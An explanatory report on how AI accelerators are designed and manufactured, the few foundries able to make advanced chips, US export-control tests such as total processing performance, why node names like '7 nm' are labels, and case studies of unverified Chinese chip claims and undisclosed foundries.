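# Undisclosed foundries and the verification of manufacturing claims for AI chips

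## How AI chips are designed by one company and made by others

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor designed to perform, in parallel, the very large numbers of multiplications and additions needed to train and run AI models. Most companies that sell AI chips do not own factories that can make them. Nvidia and AMD, for example, design their chips and pay a contract manufacturer to produce them. The industry calls a company like Nvidia a fabless designer and its manufacturer a foundry.

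Many chip designers publicly name the companies that make their chips. Nvidia has said for years that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that dominates the foundry business, makes most of its processors. Other designers announce a new chip without naming its manufacturer, though they sometimes disclose the generation of manufacturing technology. Buyers, investors and governments then cannot easily tell which process produced the chip, in which country, or whether the order was legal. On October 7, 2022, the United States issued the first of a series of rules that restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, and these rules also bind factories in Taiwan and South Korea.

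### From design file to server

Nvidia's engineers design a data-center processor such as Blackwell by describing the circuit in a specialized programming language, simulating it, and using commercial design software to turn the description into a physical layout. Chip designers also license ready-made design blocks from other companies, such as processor cores from Arm and, from Synopsys and Cadence, the circuits that connect a chip to its memory or to other chips. Some designers also hire a design-service firm, which completes the layout and often places the order with the foundry in its own name. Broadcom has long worked with Google in roughly this way on Google's AI chips, and smaller designers go to firms such as Alchip or Global Unichip in Taiwan.

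Tape-out is when the designer hands the finished design file to the foundry. The file, typically in GDS format, contains the polygons that make up each layer of the chip, but no figure for how fast the chip will run. The foundry or a specialist mask shop then writes each layer onto a photomask, a plate that carries the pattern for one exposure. An advanced chip needs dozens of masks. In the factory, machines coat a 300 mm silicon wafer, expose it through a mask, etch it and deposit new material, repeating this cycle for about three months. Testers probe the finished wafer, and a saw cuts it into dies, the individual pieces of patterned silicon.

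The share of dies that work, called the yield, falls quickly as dies get larger. In the simplest model, which assumes defects are scattered at random, yield is e^(−D×A), where D is the number of defects per square centimeter and A is the die's area. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, reports that Huawei went from two logic dies of about 665 mm² in its Ascend 910C to two of about 400 mm² in the Ascend 950, and suggests that yield is the likely reason. At an illustrative 0.2 defects per square centimeter, the larger die would yield 26% and the smaller one 45%.

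Packaging turns dies into finished chips. A single logic die cannot be much larger than 850 mm², so designers who want more computing power put several in one package. Blackwell joins two large logic dies with eight stacks of memory dies, known as high-bandwidth memory (HBM). All of these sit on an interposer, a slab of silicon whose dense copper wiring carries data between logic and memory. TSMC does this packaging itself under the name CoWoS. Other chips go to an outsourced assembly and test company (OSAT), such as ASE or Amkor, which packages dies from any foundry and tests the result.

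Even a chip with a well-known maker can contain parts made by different companies. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from memory companies, mainly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and its newest generation has a logic die at the bottom of each stack. Samsung's foundry makes some of those logic dies, so an accelerator from TSMC may contain one made by Samsung.

After final testing, the chip goes to a server maker such as Foxconn, Quanta or Supermicro, which mounts it on a board with power supply, cooling and networking. The server maker sells the machine to a cloud company, a reseller or a government, and the buyer may rent it out.

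### What each company in the chain can see

Each of these companies handles the chip or a description of it, and each has a different part of the information an outside checker would want.

| Party | Design file | Process used | Transistor count | Finished chip's performance | Final buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Yes | Chose it, and relies on the foundry to have run it | Yes | Yes | Its direct customers, often resellers or server makers |
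| Licensor of design blocks | Its own block only | The process it adapted the block for | No | Published figures only | No |
| Design-service firm | Most or all of it | Yes | Yes | Expected figures | Its client, seldom the client's customers |
| Foundry | Holds it, but a contract may forbid analysis | Yes, at once | An estimate for each die; the package total only if it does the packaging or the OSAT reports back | Hard to work out from the file | Whoever placed the order |
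| OSAT | No | What the foundry or designer tells it | The number of dies in the package; needs the foundry's figure for each | In part, through the designer's test program | A shipping address |
| Server maker | No | Published claims only | Published claims only | Yes, by running the chip | Its own customer, who may resell or rent out the machine |

The entries for foundries and OSATs largely follow *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. BIS wanted foundries to catch customers who lied about what they were ordering. It concluded that a foundry can verify its own process immediately, but that verifying a transistor count requires communication between the foundry and the OSAT. Performance was the hardest to verify. Contracts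 can stop a foundry from analyzing a customer's design file, and BIS added that even a file the foundry is free to analyze is a poor guide to performance.

BIS also described how a customer could exploit the split. The customer orders a die with a transistor count just under the level that would make the foundry suspicious, then hires a separate OSAT to combine it with others into a package well over the limit. This can work even if the foundry and the OSAT are both honest, because the foundry sees only an innocuous die and the OSAT cannot count the transistors in the dies it packages.

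A foundry can roughly estimate a chip's transistor count without seeing the contents of the design file. It multiplies the die's area by the maximum number of transistors per square millimeter that its process can achieve. BIS accepts this figure but notes that it may be significantly higher than the true count, because real designs never fill every square millimeter at maximum density. The method can therefore rule out a small die as a powerful AI chip, but it can't confirm that a large die is one.

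Of the parties in the table, the designer comes closest to having a full view. This doesn't help a verifier much, because the designer's own statement is usually what needs checking.

### The companies that can make advanced AI chips

Four companies make chips in volume on a process of the 7 nm generation or newer ("7 nm" is the name of a generation, not a measurement). The market shares in the next table come from Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026) and cover foundry revenue from all processes, including older ones.

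| Company | Home | Most advanced process in production | AI chips in 2026 | Share of foundry revenue, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Taiwan | 2 nm | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom | 75% |
| Samsung Foundry | South Korea | 2 nm | A 4 nm inference chip for Nvidia | 6.4% |
| SMIC | China | N+3, between 7 nm and 5 nm | Huawei | About 5% |
| Intel | United States | 2 nm class | Mainly its own products | Not ranked |

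TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) reports similar figures for the previous quarter: TSMC had nearly $40.2 billion in revenue and 72.5% of the market, Samsung had $3.26 billion and 5.9%, and SMIC had just over $3 billion and 5.4%. The gap between TSMC and Samsung has widened since the second quarter of 2024, when TSMC had 65% and Samsung 10% in Counterpoint's series.

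Both rankings understate the concentration in AI chips because they include UMC and GlobalFoundries, fourth and fifth by revenue, which make nothing at 7 nm or below. Some analysts publish much lower figures for TSMC because they count a broader market. ZDNet Korea's *'파운드리 2.0' 시대 활짝…TSMC 38%, 삼성전자 4%* (2026) reports a Counterpoint estimate of 38% for 2025, in a $320 billion market that also includes packaging houses, mask makers and companies that manufacture their own designs. IDC (2026), which also uses a broad definition, expects 44% for 2026. The narrow measure is the relevant one for working out who could have made a particular AI processor.

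Nearly all the well-known accelerators come from TSMC. Nvidia's Blackwell uses TSMC's 4 nm process, and the next generation, Rubin, uses N3P, a 3 nm process. Samsung has made slower progress with AI customers, and Counterpoint names the yield of its 2 nm process as the key to winning more advanced orders. ZDNet Korea reported in March 2026 that Samsung would make a new 4 nm Nvidia chip for running models rather than training them. Samsung and Intel beat TSMC to market with 2 nm devices in early 2026, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), but these were Samsung's own phone processor, the Exynos 2600, and Intel's own PC processor, Panther Lake.

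SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns, because export controls keep them out of China. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's N+3 process fits 113 million transistors per square millimeter, against about 224 million for TSMC's N3P. Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain at the equivalent of 5 nm until at least the end of the decade. Huawei's Ascend 950 uses N+3.

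Because there are so few candidate foundries, knowing a chip's process generation alone narrows the list considerably. If a designer truthfully announces a 3 nm chip without naming the foundry, SMIC is effectively ruled out. A 7 nm or 5 nm chip could come from a Taiwanese, Korean, American or Chinese foundry, and the foundry's identity matters most legally in that range.

### Why designers rarely change foundry

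A chip's layout is specific to one manufacturing process at one foundry. Before layout begins, the foundry supplies a process design kit, which contains electrical models of its transistors, the spacing rules for every layer, and usually libraries of small standard circuits. Engineers tune timing and power consumption to those models. Samsung's 4 nm transistors differ from TSMC's in dimensions and electrical behavior, so a designer switching from one to the other has to redo the layout and verify it again. The designer also needs versions of any licensed blocks for the new process, which the licensors may not have made.

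The next expense is a set of masks, which costs many millions of dollars for a leading process and can't be used at any other foundry. Fixing a mistake found only in finished silicon requires new masks for at least some layers and delays the chip by months.

Chip designers also have to book manufacturing capacity well ahead, and one that gives up its place can't count on getting it back. TrendForce found TSMC's 5/4 nm and 3 nm capacity fully booked in the second quarter of 2026. IDC reported that TSMC had raised its 3 nm target to 165,000 wafers a month and its CoWoS packaging target to 125,000, and had raised wafer prices by more than 5%. Counterpoint found that demand for both wafers and packaging still exceeded supply in the third quarter, and it expects foundries to stay busy through 2027.

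Companies sometimes use two foundries for one product. In 2015, Apple ordered its A9 phone processor from both Samsung and TSMC, and the two versions had different dies of different sizes. Because a given die layout practically always comes from one foundry, it can help identify the maker even though a product name may cover chips from more than one.

### How US rules reach factories abroad

BIS enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. A supplier may need a license, meaning government permission for a particular sale, depending on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and how they will use it.

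The Entity List names organizations that no seller, anywhere in the world, may supply with controlled goods without a license. BIS added 13 Chinese entities involved in developing advanced AI chips in October 2023 and another 16 entities in January 2025, 14 of them listed under China and two under Singapore. A listing applies to organizations by name, so a company can try to evade it through a subsidiary or shell company, and BIS says it has observed persistent efforts to do so.

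For the item itself, the main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations (multiplying two numbers and adding a third) a chip can perform per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies by 2 because datasheets count each multiply-accumulate as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. If a chip supports several sizes, the highest result counts, and designers cannot include the extra speed some chips gain by skipping zeros.

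The main threshold is a TPP of 4,800. A chip reaches it with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Current accelerators exceed this. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's Ascend 950DT performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, for a TPP of 8,000, and Nvidia's B300 performs 13,500 trillion at 4 bits, for a TPP of 54,000.

A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls into category 3A090.a, the US control category for the most powerful AI chips. According to *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, a legal alert on the October 2023 rules, BIS added a second test, performance density, to stop buyers from combining many small chips into the equivalent of one restricted chip. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the logic dies in square millimeters. A data-center chip with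 a TPP of 1,600 or more is also in 3A090.a if its density is at least 5.92. For example, a 250 mm² data-center chip with a TPP of 2,000 has a density of 8, so it falls into the category.

TPP is awkward to verify because BIS assumes a chip's peak rate is the highest one its manufacturer advertises. This works well enough for chips from an established company with thousands of customers, because buyers would notice a false figure. There is no such check on a chip from a small company that publishes nothing.

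The third element, the foreign direct product rule, matters to factories in Taiwan and South Korea because it brings a chip made abroad under US control if US technology or software was used to make it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) sets out two ways this can happen. The chip may be the immediate product of specified technology or software, such as the programs that designers use for layout. Or it may come from a plant where even one piece of essential equipment, including testing machines, is itself the product of such technology. Since every leading foundry relies on American equipment, the rule in practice covers TSMC's and Samsung's advanced chips as if they had been exported from the United States.

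For AI chips, the rule used to apply mainly to goods bound for certain countries or for Chinese-headquartered companies. It now applies worldwide, and BIS kept that scope in the rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Not every sale needs a license. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) lists about 40 countries where a license was already required, as it was for companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever they operate. The November rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some US-headquartered buyers there. It also requires a license to supply chips to a data center when the supplier knows that the center will give companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP in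 total, or about 222 B300s.

A separate version of the foreign direct product rule applies to certain companies on the Entity List. BIS created it for Huawei and extended it in 2022 to other Chinese organizations, according to Learn Export Compliance, a training firm. It covers any item made with the specified US technology, however weak the chip, but only if the supplier knows that a listed company is a party to the deal. Epoch AI cites a teardown, a physical examination of the opened chip, that found logic dies from TSMC inside Huawei's Ascend 910C. In January 2025 BIS responded to the general problem of hidden customers by presuming that advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless it has reason to trust the designer or the packaging company.

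## What a claim about a manufacturing process asserts

BIS wrote its presumption because a designer may mislead its own foundry. People outside the supply chain have less information than the foundry, often only a phrase in a press release such as "a domestically made 7 nm AI chip". Such a phrase combines several claims, some of which can be true while others are false.

Two reports from 2026 differ in how much they specify. Wang (2026) reported in *Tesla AI5 chip reportedly completes tape-out for Samsung's Texas fab* that Samsung had finished the tape-out of its version of Tesla's AI5 chip and would make it in Taylor, Texas, on a 2 nm process. That claim specifies the process node, foundry, location and stage of production. Broadcom (2026) announced that it had begun shipping a 2 nm processor to Fujitsu, but named neither the foundry nor the country. A reader can still narrow the maker to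 TSMC, Samsung or Intel, because no other company has a 2 nm-class process in production.

| Part of the claim | Typical wording | Evidence that would show it false |
|---|---|---|
| Node | "A 7 nm chip" | Structures in the opened chip too coarse for the process, or more transistors than the process can fit |
| Foundry | "Made by SMIC" | Structures that match another foundry's process, or another foundry's order records |
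| Country | "Made in China" | Factory or customs records that place wafer production elsewhere |
| Maturity | "In mass production" | A foundry that has received no design file, or sales of only a few samples |
| Independence | "No foreign technology" | One foreign license, design program, factory machine or memory die |

A true statement about the foundry may cover only some of the chips sold under a name, as with Apple's A9. TechInsights' *A Tale of Two Foundries (TSMC and HLMC) and One Design House* links a Wi-Fi module from HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design company, to both TSMC and HLMC, a foundry in Shanghai, so opening a single phone would have revealed only one of the two.

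The foundry's name doesn't identify the country of manufacture either. TSMC makes chips in Taiwan, the United States, Japan and mainland China, and its plant in Nanjing offers a 16 nm process. Where a foundry runs the same process in two countries, the silicon may look the same, so a checker needs factory or shipping records. News reports also confuse the country of design with the country of manufacture. *Qualcomm's 2nm tape-out adds momentum to India's semiconductor mission* (Shivam, 2026) describes a 2 nm chip that Qualcomm's engineers designed in Bengaluru, Chennai and Hyderabad, and notes that a foundry outside India would make it.

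A chip design goes through at least four stages of maturity. In simulation, the designer's software predicts speed and power from the foundry's models. Tape-out commits the design to masks, but the first wafers may still fail. Working samples show that the circuit functions but give little information about yield or cost. Customers can buy the chip in quantity only once it reaches volume production. Alchip (2026), the Taiwanese design-service firm, distinguished most of these stages in describing its 2 nm work, which included one very large chip still in design, several designs in tape-out, and test chips that had worked at the first attempt. A careless summary could report any of these as "Alchip has a 2 nm chip" without giving the stage.

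The node may also describe only part of a product. The design platform in Alchip's announcement combines 2 nm computing dies with input-output dies made on 3 nm or 5 nm processes. A seller could truthfully call the finished package a 2 nm chip, although much of its silicon came from older processes.

Independence from foreign technology is the broadest part of a claim and the easiest to get wrong. A company that claims independence might mean that it wrote its own instruction set, that it licensed no circuit blocks, that its layout software is domestic, or that a domestic foundry made the wafers. None of these implies the next. The strongest claim would also require that the factory use no foreign machines, but SMIC has relied on Dutch lithography equipment.

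### Why "7 nm" is a label

Under an older convention for logic chips, the number in a node's name was half the metal pitch, the distance from one wire to the next in the tightest wiring layer. The 2020 International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), a forecast by industry engineers quoted in EDACafe (2020), put the metal pitch of that year's most advanced chips at 36 nm. By the old convention those chips would have been called 18 nm, but their manufacturers called them 5 nm. The roadmap criticized such numbers because they "do not correspond to any meaningful and measurable quantity" related to density. IRDS's *More Moore* (2016) had already acknowledged that foundries had no agreed way of naming nodes.

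Engineers compare processes by dimensions they can measure. Besides metal pitch, they use gate pitch, the distance from one transistor's gate to the next with space for an electrical contact between them. They also compare SRAM cell area, which is the area of the circuit, usually six transistors, that stores one bit of on-chip memory. Transistor density is the number of transistors per square millimeter, and the published figure for a process normally refers to its most compact logic circuits.

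Density follows from the pitches and the design of the standard circuits. In TSMC's first 7 nm process, called N7, the gate pitch is 57 nm and the metal pitch 40 nm. A NAND gate, a basic circuit of four transistors, is three gate pitches wide and, in the densest library, six metal pitches tall:

171 nm × 240 nm = 41,040 nm²

About 24.4 million four-transistor logic gates fit in a square millimeter of an N7 chip, which gives 97.5 million transistors. Analysts usually take a weighted average of this figure (60%) and the transistor density of a larger storage circuit (40%), which comes to about 91 million per square millimeter.

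Four companies have sold or described processes of the "7 nm" generation:

| Process | Gate pitch | Metal pitch | SRAM cell area | Peak density, million transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N7 | 57 nm | 40 nm | 0.027 µm² | About 91 |
| Samsung 7LPP | 54 nm | 36 nm | 0.026 µm² | About 95 |
| Intel 7 (figures for its original 10 nm version) | 54 nm | 36 nm | 0.031 µm² | About 101 |
| SMIC N+2 | About 63 nm | About 42 nm | No company figure | Roughly 90 |

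None of the dimensions in the table is 7 nm. Intel marketed its process as 10 nm until 2021, when it renamed an improved version "Intel 7" to align its numbering with its competitors'. The dimensions for SMIC's process come from outsiders who examined its chips, and the density estimate is rougher than the others.

The four are at least similar, whereas processes that shared older labels differed more. A post on the industry forum SemiWiki lists a gate pitch of 64 nm and a metal pitch of 48 nm for Samsung's 10 nm process. Intel's process, also called 10 nm at the time, had pitches of 54 nm and 36 nm. The same layout, scaled to each pair of pitches, would take up 58% more area on Samsung's process than on Intel's.

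A claim of "7 nm" is hard to refute when the designer names no foundry, because no standard sets how coarse a process may be before the label becomes false. A false claim of "TSMC N7" is much riskier, because anyone with the right laboratory can compare the chip with known samples of that process.

### What the density of one chip can rule out

Nvidia's A100, an AI processor released in 2020, has about 54.2 billion transistors on a die of 826 mm². TSMC makes it on a version of its 7 nm process.

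54,200 million ÷ 826 mm² ≈ 66 million transistors per mm²

That is only 72% of N7's peak, because some parts of a large processor need larger, faster transistors, and the circuits that drive signals off the chip shrink little from one generation to the next. Wiring also forces designers to leave gaps between transistors.

A chip's transistor density sets a lower limit on the density its process can reach. The A100's 66 million transistors per square millimeter rule out the 10 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung, which reach a little over 50 million, and everything older. They don't rule out 5 nm or 3 nm, because a designer can use a dense process sparsely. Matching the A100 to the nearest published peak might therefore identify the wrong process. The method also depends on an honest transistor count, which normally comes from the designer. Measuring the structures inside the chip avoids this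 problem.

### The legal "16/14 nanometer node"

Export controls need a boundary that stays fixed when a company renames a process. The Bureau of Industry and Security set one in its January 2025 rule, which defines the "16/14 nanometer node" by the "Node Range" figure in the 2016 IRDS white paper. That white paper also reported no agreement on node names.

The IRDS figure lists a gate pitch of 70 nm and a metal pitch of 56 nm for the 16/14 label. TSMC's 16 nm process has larger pitches, about 90 nm and 64 nm. If lawyers treated the roadmap's dimensions as upper limits, a process that TSMC sells as 16 nm would fall outside the legal definition of the 16/14 nm node.

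BIS avoids most of this difficulty because its due diligence rule covers any logic chip that is made at the 16/14 nm node or below, or that has a non-planar transistor architecture. In a planar transistor, current flows through a flat channel under the gate. In a non-planar one, the channel stands up as a fin or passes through the gate as a wire or sheet, so the gate controls it from several sides. Foundries adopted fins at about the 16/14 nm generation, and whether a chip has them can be checked under a microscope. Intel adopted them earlier, in a process it called 22 nm, so chips made on that process meet the test despite the larger number.

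In October 2022, BIS set its limit for dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the main type of computer memory, at an "18 nm half-pitch". In December 2024 it replaced that phrase with figures derived from the roadmap, including a memory cell area below 0.0019 µm². BIS then found that these figures described a theoretical model and did not cover actual DRAM of the 18 nm generation. In January 2025 it raised the cell limit to 0.0026 µm² and lowered the density limit from 0.288 to 0.20 gigabits per square millimeter. It also added a separate test for dies with more than 3,000 vertical connections through the silicon.

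The rule for logic applies to the manufacturing process, so a sparse layout doesn't move a chip into an older category. By this definition the three chips below fall in the same category, although promoters or news reports describe them as 12 nm, 2 nm and 14 nm, which makes them sound a decade apart.

### Zhonghao Xinying's Chana

Zhonghao Xinying, also known as CL Tech, is a fabless designer in Hangzhou. Its founder, Yanggong Yifan, previously worked on Google's AI chips. Nenni, in *AI start-up offers local alternative to Google's TPU*, reproduces a South China Morning Post report on the company's main product, Chana. The company says Chana delivers up to 1.5 times the computing performance of the A100. In a speech, Yanggong said the company achieved this on "a manufacturing process that is an order of magnitude lower" than that of leading foreign processors.

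An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, which doesn't fit on any reading of the phrase. Ten times 7 nm is 70 nm, which would put Chana on a process from the mid-2000s, and a tenth of 7 nm would be more advanced than anything in production. TrendForce's *China’s Zhonghao Xinying Claims TPU 1.5× Faster than NVIDIA A100* (2025) cites the Chinese financial site EastMoney as reporting mass production on a 12 nm process. TSMC's 12 nm process fits roughly a third as many transistors per square millimeter as its 7 nm process, N7, not a tenth. Yanggong probably meant an older generation, and the English phrase probably overstates the original Chinese.

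The performance figure is more plausible than the wording suggests. At about 34 million transistors per square millimeter, a 12 nm die the size of the A100's could hold at most 28 billion, about half the A100's total. But a chip that does only AI arithmetic can leave out circuits that Nvidia includes for other work, and a designer can put several dies in one package. The company may also have compared the chips on workloads that suit its own.

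Zhonghao Xinying has not disclosed its foundry. The 12 nm label, itself secondhand, narrows the possibilities much less than a 3 nm label would, because TSMC, Samsung, GlobalFoundries, UMC and SMIC have all offered processes of the 16 to 12 nm class. The omission matters because of the chip's claimed performance. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a TPP of 4,992. If "1.5 times" refers to this peak rate, Chana's TPP is about 7,500, far above the US threshold of 4,800. A Taiwanese or Korean foundry would now need a US license to make such a chip for a Chinese company. SMIC could make it and would not need US permission to sell it within China.

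There is better evidence that Chana is a commercial product. The company says mass production began in 2023, and financial filings from its planned purchase of a listed auto-parts maker show revenue of 485 million yuan that year and 598 million yuan in 2024, largely from Chana. Sales then fell to 102 million yuan in the first half of 2025. These figures make it unlikely that the chip exists only on paper, though they don't show how many were sold. Li (2026), in *China TPU chipmaker Zhonghao Xinying launches Xuyu AI processor*, reported the launch of a new processor in July 2026 and called it "self-developed", which describes its design.

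The claim of independence grew as others repeated it. Yanggong said that the company controlled its own circuit blocks and instruction set, and that its chips used no foreign technology licenses, which made them secure "from the architectural level". Tom's Hardware's *Chinese startup founded by Google engineer claims to have developed its own TPU chip* reported this as a claim to rely on no Western companies for development, design or fabrication, though Yanggong's quoted words don't mention fabrication. The article also called the chip "Ghana" and said it was 42% more efficient than the A100, whereas the company had claimed that its cost per unit of computing was 42% of Nvidia's.

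### Dishan's 2 nm design

Dishan Technology, founded in Shanghai in 2021, is developing what it calls a 2 nm AI processor. In April 2026, TrendForce's *Chinese Startup Dishan Reportedly Develops 2nm AI Chip in Prototype Verification* relayed reports that the design had reached "prototype verification" but not tape-out, when the finished design is sent to a foundry. The prototype therefore can't be the 2 nm chip itself. Engineers at this stage commonly run the circuit in simulation or on reprogrammable chips. Dishan had aimed to finish pre-tape-out checks by the end of 2025 and begin mass production in early 2026, but it missed both targets. Commercial use is now reportedly expected in late 2028 or 2029.

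Outsiders can test Dishan's figures. DIGITIMES's *China's 2nm AI GPU hits prototype, production unclear* lists about 170 billion transistors on an 800 mm² die, or 212 million per square millimeter. SMIC's N+3 process, which Epoch AI estimates at 113 million per square millimeter, could fit only about 90 billion transistors in that area. Even on TSMC's N3P, which peaks at about 224 million, the chip would have to reach 95% of peak density, whereas the A100 reaches 72% of its own process's peak. The design therefore requires a process of about the 2 nm generation, and no Chinese foundry has one. According to TrendForce's report, Chinese manufacturing is at the 7 nm level, and Huali, another Shanghai foundry, is preparing to join SMIC there.

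Dishan has disclosed little about its foundry partners. Its design includes CoWoS-L, TSMC's name for one of its packaging methods. Dishan may hope to use TSMC, or it may be using the name loosely for any package of that type.

The performance figures fit the label less well. DIGITIMES reports simulated speeds of about 50 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers, 100 trillion on 16-bit numbers and up to 400 trillion on 4-bit numbers. Multiplying each speed by its number size gives a TPP of 1,600, about a third of the A100's, although the chip has three times as many transistors. DIGITIMES says the simulated performance approaches that of Nvidia's H100 and H200. This is roughly true for 32-bit numbers, on which the H100 reaches 67 trillion, but on the 16-bit numbers common in AI training the H100 reaches about 990 trillion. Either the published figures leave out most of the chip's AI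 circuits, or a 2 nm design would be slower at AI work than the A100, a 7 nm chip from 2020.

A laboratory cannot refute any of this yet, because there is no chip to open. The only manufacturing claim Dishan can support today is that it has a design intended for such a process.

### Wei Shaojun's 14 nm chip

At an industry summit in Beijing, Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, argued that the way a chip is assembled could make up for its older node. According to Tom's Hardware's *China claims domestically-designed 14nm logic chips can rival 4nm Nvidia silicon*, Wei described 14 nm logic bonded directly to 18 nm DRAM, performing 120 trillion operations per second, or 2 trillion per second per watt.

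The bonding joins copper contacts on the two pieces of silicon, with far more connections than ordinary packaging allows. Processors often sit idle while waiting for data from memory, so a slower chip with faster access to its data can sometimes finish a task first. The bonding does not make the transistors smaller. "14 nm that rivals 4 nm" is therefore a claim about performance on certain workloads. A laboratory that found 14 nm transistors would confirm the process but would not have tested the performance comparison.

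Wei gave too few figures to judge the chip. If the 120 trillion figure refers to 32-bit numbers, the chip would beat Nvidia's H100, which TSMC makes on a 4 nm process. If it refers to 16-bit numbers, the chip would run at about an eighth of the H100's speed. Wei also didn't confirm that anyone had made a working chip.

Firmer details came in July 2026. DIGITIMES's *Tsinghua chip veteran’s US$1.8bn 3D AI chip startup targets China’s GPU gap* (2026) reported that Wei had unveiled Shanghai Orient Computing Core Technology, a company valued at 12.2 billion yuan. Less than two weeks later, Mujtaba (2026), in *China Develops Its First 3.5D "Infinity Chiplet" & 3D DRAM Tech*, described a company called DFSX and its DF1000, a 14 nm accelerator with stacked DRAM. DFSX is very likely Wei's company, since the letters fit Dongfang Suanxin, the Chinese for "Orient Computing Core".

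The DF1000 has a stated speed of 520 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a little over half the H100's, and a stated memory bandwidth of 6.4 terabytes per second, nearly double the H100's 3.35. If both figures hold, Wei's argument is reasonable for tasks limited mostly by memory but wrong for tasks limited by arithmetic. Independent benchmarks could settle that regardless of who made the chip.

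DFSX also presented the DF1000 as the product of an entirely domestic supply chain. The 14 nm claim is believable, because SMIC has made chips of that generation for years. "Domestic supply chain" is less clear. It could mean that Chinese companies made the logic, the memory and the package, which order records could confirm. It could also mean that no foreign equipment touched the wafers. A single imported machine on the production line would make that false, and examining the finished chip would probably not reveal the machine.

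## Why a designer may not name its foundry

Chinese designers often launch AI chips without naming a foundry or even a process node. TrendForce's *China's GPU Vendors Roll Out New Architectures and Products* (2026) describes three launches from January 2026, by the graphics processing unit (GPU) makers Iluvatar CoreX, Sunrise and MetaX. It covers memory types, software and comparisons with Nvidia's products, but gives no manufacturer for any of the three. Zhonghao Xinying has not named the maker of Chana either. A company can have several reasons for not naming its foundry, most of which would apply to a legal chip.

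### Confidentiality and scarce capacity

Foundries hold designs from companies that compete with one another, so their customers expect discretion. Their contracts normally bind both sides to confidentiality. TSMC routinely declines to discuss individual customers, and its annual reports refer to even the largest as "Customer A" and "Customer B". International accounting rules require a company to report the revenue from any customer that accounts for 10% or more of its total revenue, but do not require it to identify the customer.

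Confidentiality better explains why a foundry doesn't name its customers than why a designer doesn't name its foundry. Foundries rarely object when a customer wants to advertise the foundry's process, and Nvidia, AMD and Apple all name TSMC. A designer that says its contract prevents disclosure may never have asked the foundry for permission.

Small designers have a stronger commercial reason for secrecy, because they gain nothing by telling rivals where they have found manufacturing capacity. According to Bamboo Works' *Iluvvatar makes GPU microchops*, scarce manufacturing slots typically go to larger companies such as Huawei, and smaller ones often have to look elsewhere.

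Naming the foundry could also expose prices and volumes. MetaX's *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2025), the draft prospectus for its Shanghai listing, reports that in 2024 the company bought 398 million yuan (about $55 million) of wafers and processing from a supplier it calls Company D. Suppose a competitor knew which foundry this was and that it charged $10,000 per wafer, an illustrative price for a 7 nm process. The competitor could work out that MetaX had bought at most about 5,500 wafers that year, and estimate how many chips MetaX would have to sell.

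### Fear of losing the supply

Biren, a Shanghai GPU designer, drew attention in 2022 with the BR100, a chip it claimed could match Nvidia's H100. BIS put Biren on the Entity List in October 2023, which stopped it from using TSMC, according to The Standard's *China AI chip firm Biren to launch Hong Kong IPO*. Tom's Hardware's *Biren kicks off Hong Kong IPO* links the Entity listing to a loss of 108.7 million yuan that year. Biren's Hong Kong prospectus, *全球發售* (2025), records that figure as a special loss on certain assets, a small part of the 1.74 billion yuan the company lost in 2023. Having to find a new manufacturer for its chips probably hurt Biren more than that special loss.

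Other designers could reasonably conclude from the listing that attention is dangerous, although publicity may not have caused it, since BIS can learn about a designer in other ways. A foreign foundry publicly named as the maker of a Chinese AI chip may also drop the customer as a precaution, even if the order is legal.

Iluvatar CoreX lost its chip packaging service from November 2024 to February 2025 and then moved to another supplier, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese GPU Maker Iluvatar CoreX Seeks 475 Million in Hong Kong Listing* (2025). Also in November 2024, TSMC reportedly followed US orders to stop supplying Chinese customers with AI chips at 7 nm and below. The timing suggests that the two events are connected but does not prove it.

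Designers that use a Chinese foundry also have reason to fear disclosure. SMIC has been on the Entity List since December 2020, and US rules restrict the sale of equipment to Chinese plants that make advanced logic chips. A designer that announced which SMIC plant made its processor would give BIS evidence against that plant.

### The value of the word "domestic"

Chinese state-backed buyers prefer domestic chips, and so do many investors. Shares in Moore Threads, a Beijing GPU designer, rose more than 400% on their first day of trading in December 2025, according to The Standard. MetaX's prospectus opens with a letter telling investors that China urgently needs domestic computing power and a supply chain under its own control. Sunrise has promised a "secure and controllable" chip for 2028. In China that phrase usually implies domestic supply, and Sunrise does not use it for the two generations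 before that chip.

A foreign foundry would undermine this story. In its risk section, which is more sober than its opening letter, MetaX warns that the ultimate suppliers of its HBM, design software and some of its licensed circuit blocks are mainly foreign, and that US policy restricts its access to advanced foundries. It also says that the C600 and C700, then in development, would use a domestic supply chain. This implies that the supply chain of the C500, which brought in 98% of MetaX's revenue in early 2025, was at least partly foreign.

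Moore Threads once left out a different foreign contribution. The company said it developed its chips with "original and independent intellectual property". The Information then reported, citing two people with direct knowledge, that key parts of the design came from Imagination Technologies, a British company that licenses circuit blocks to many chip designers, including Apple.

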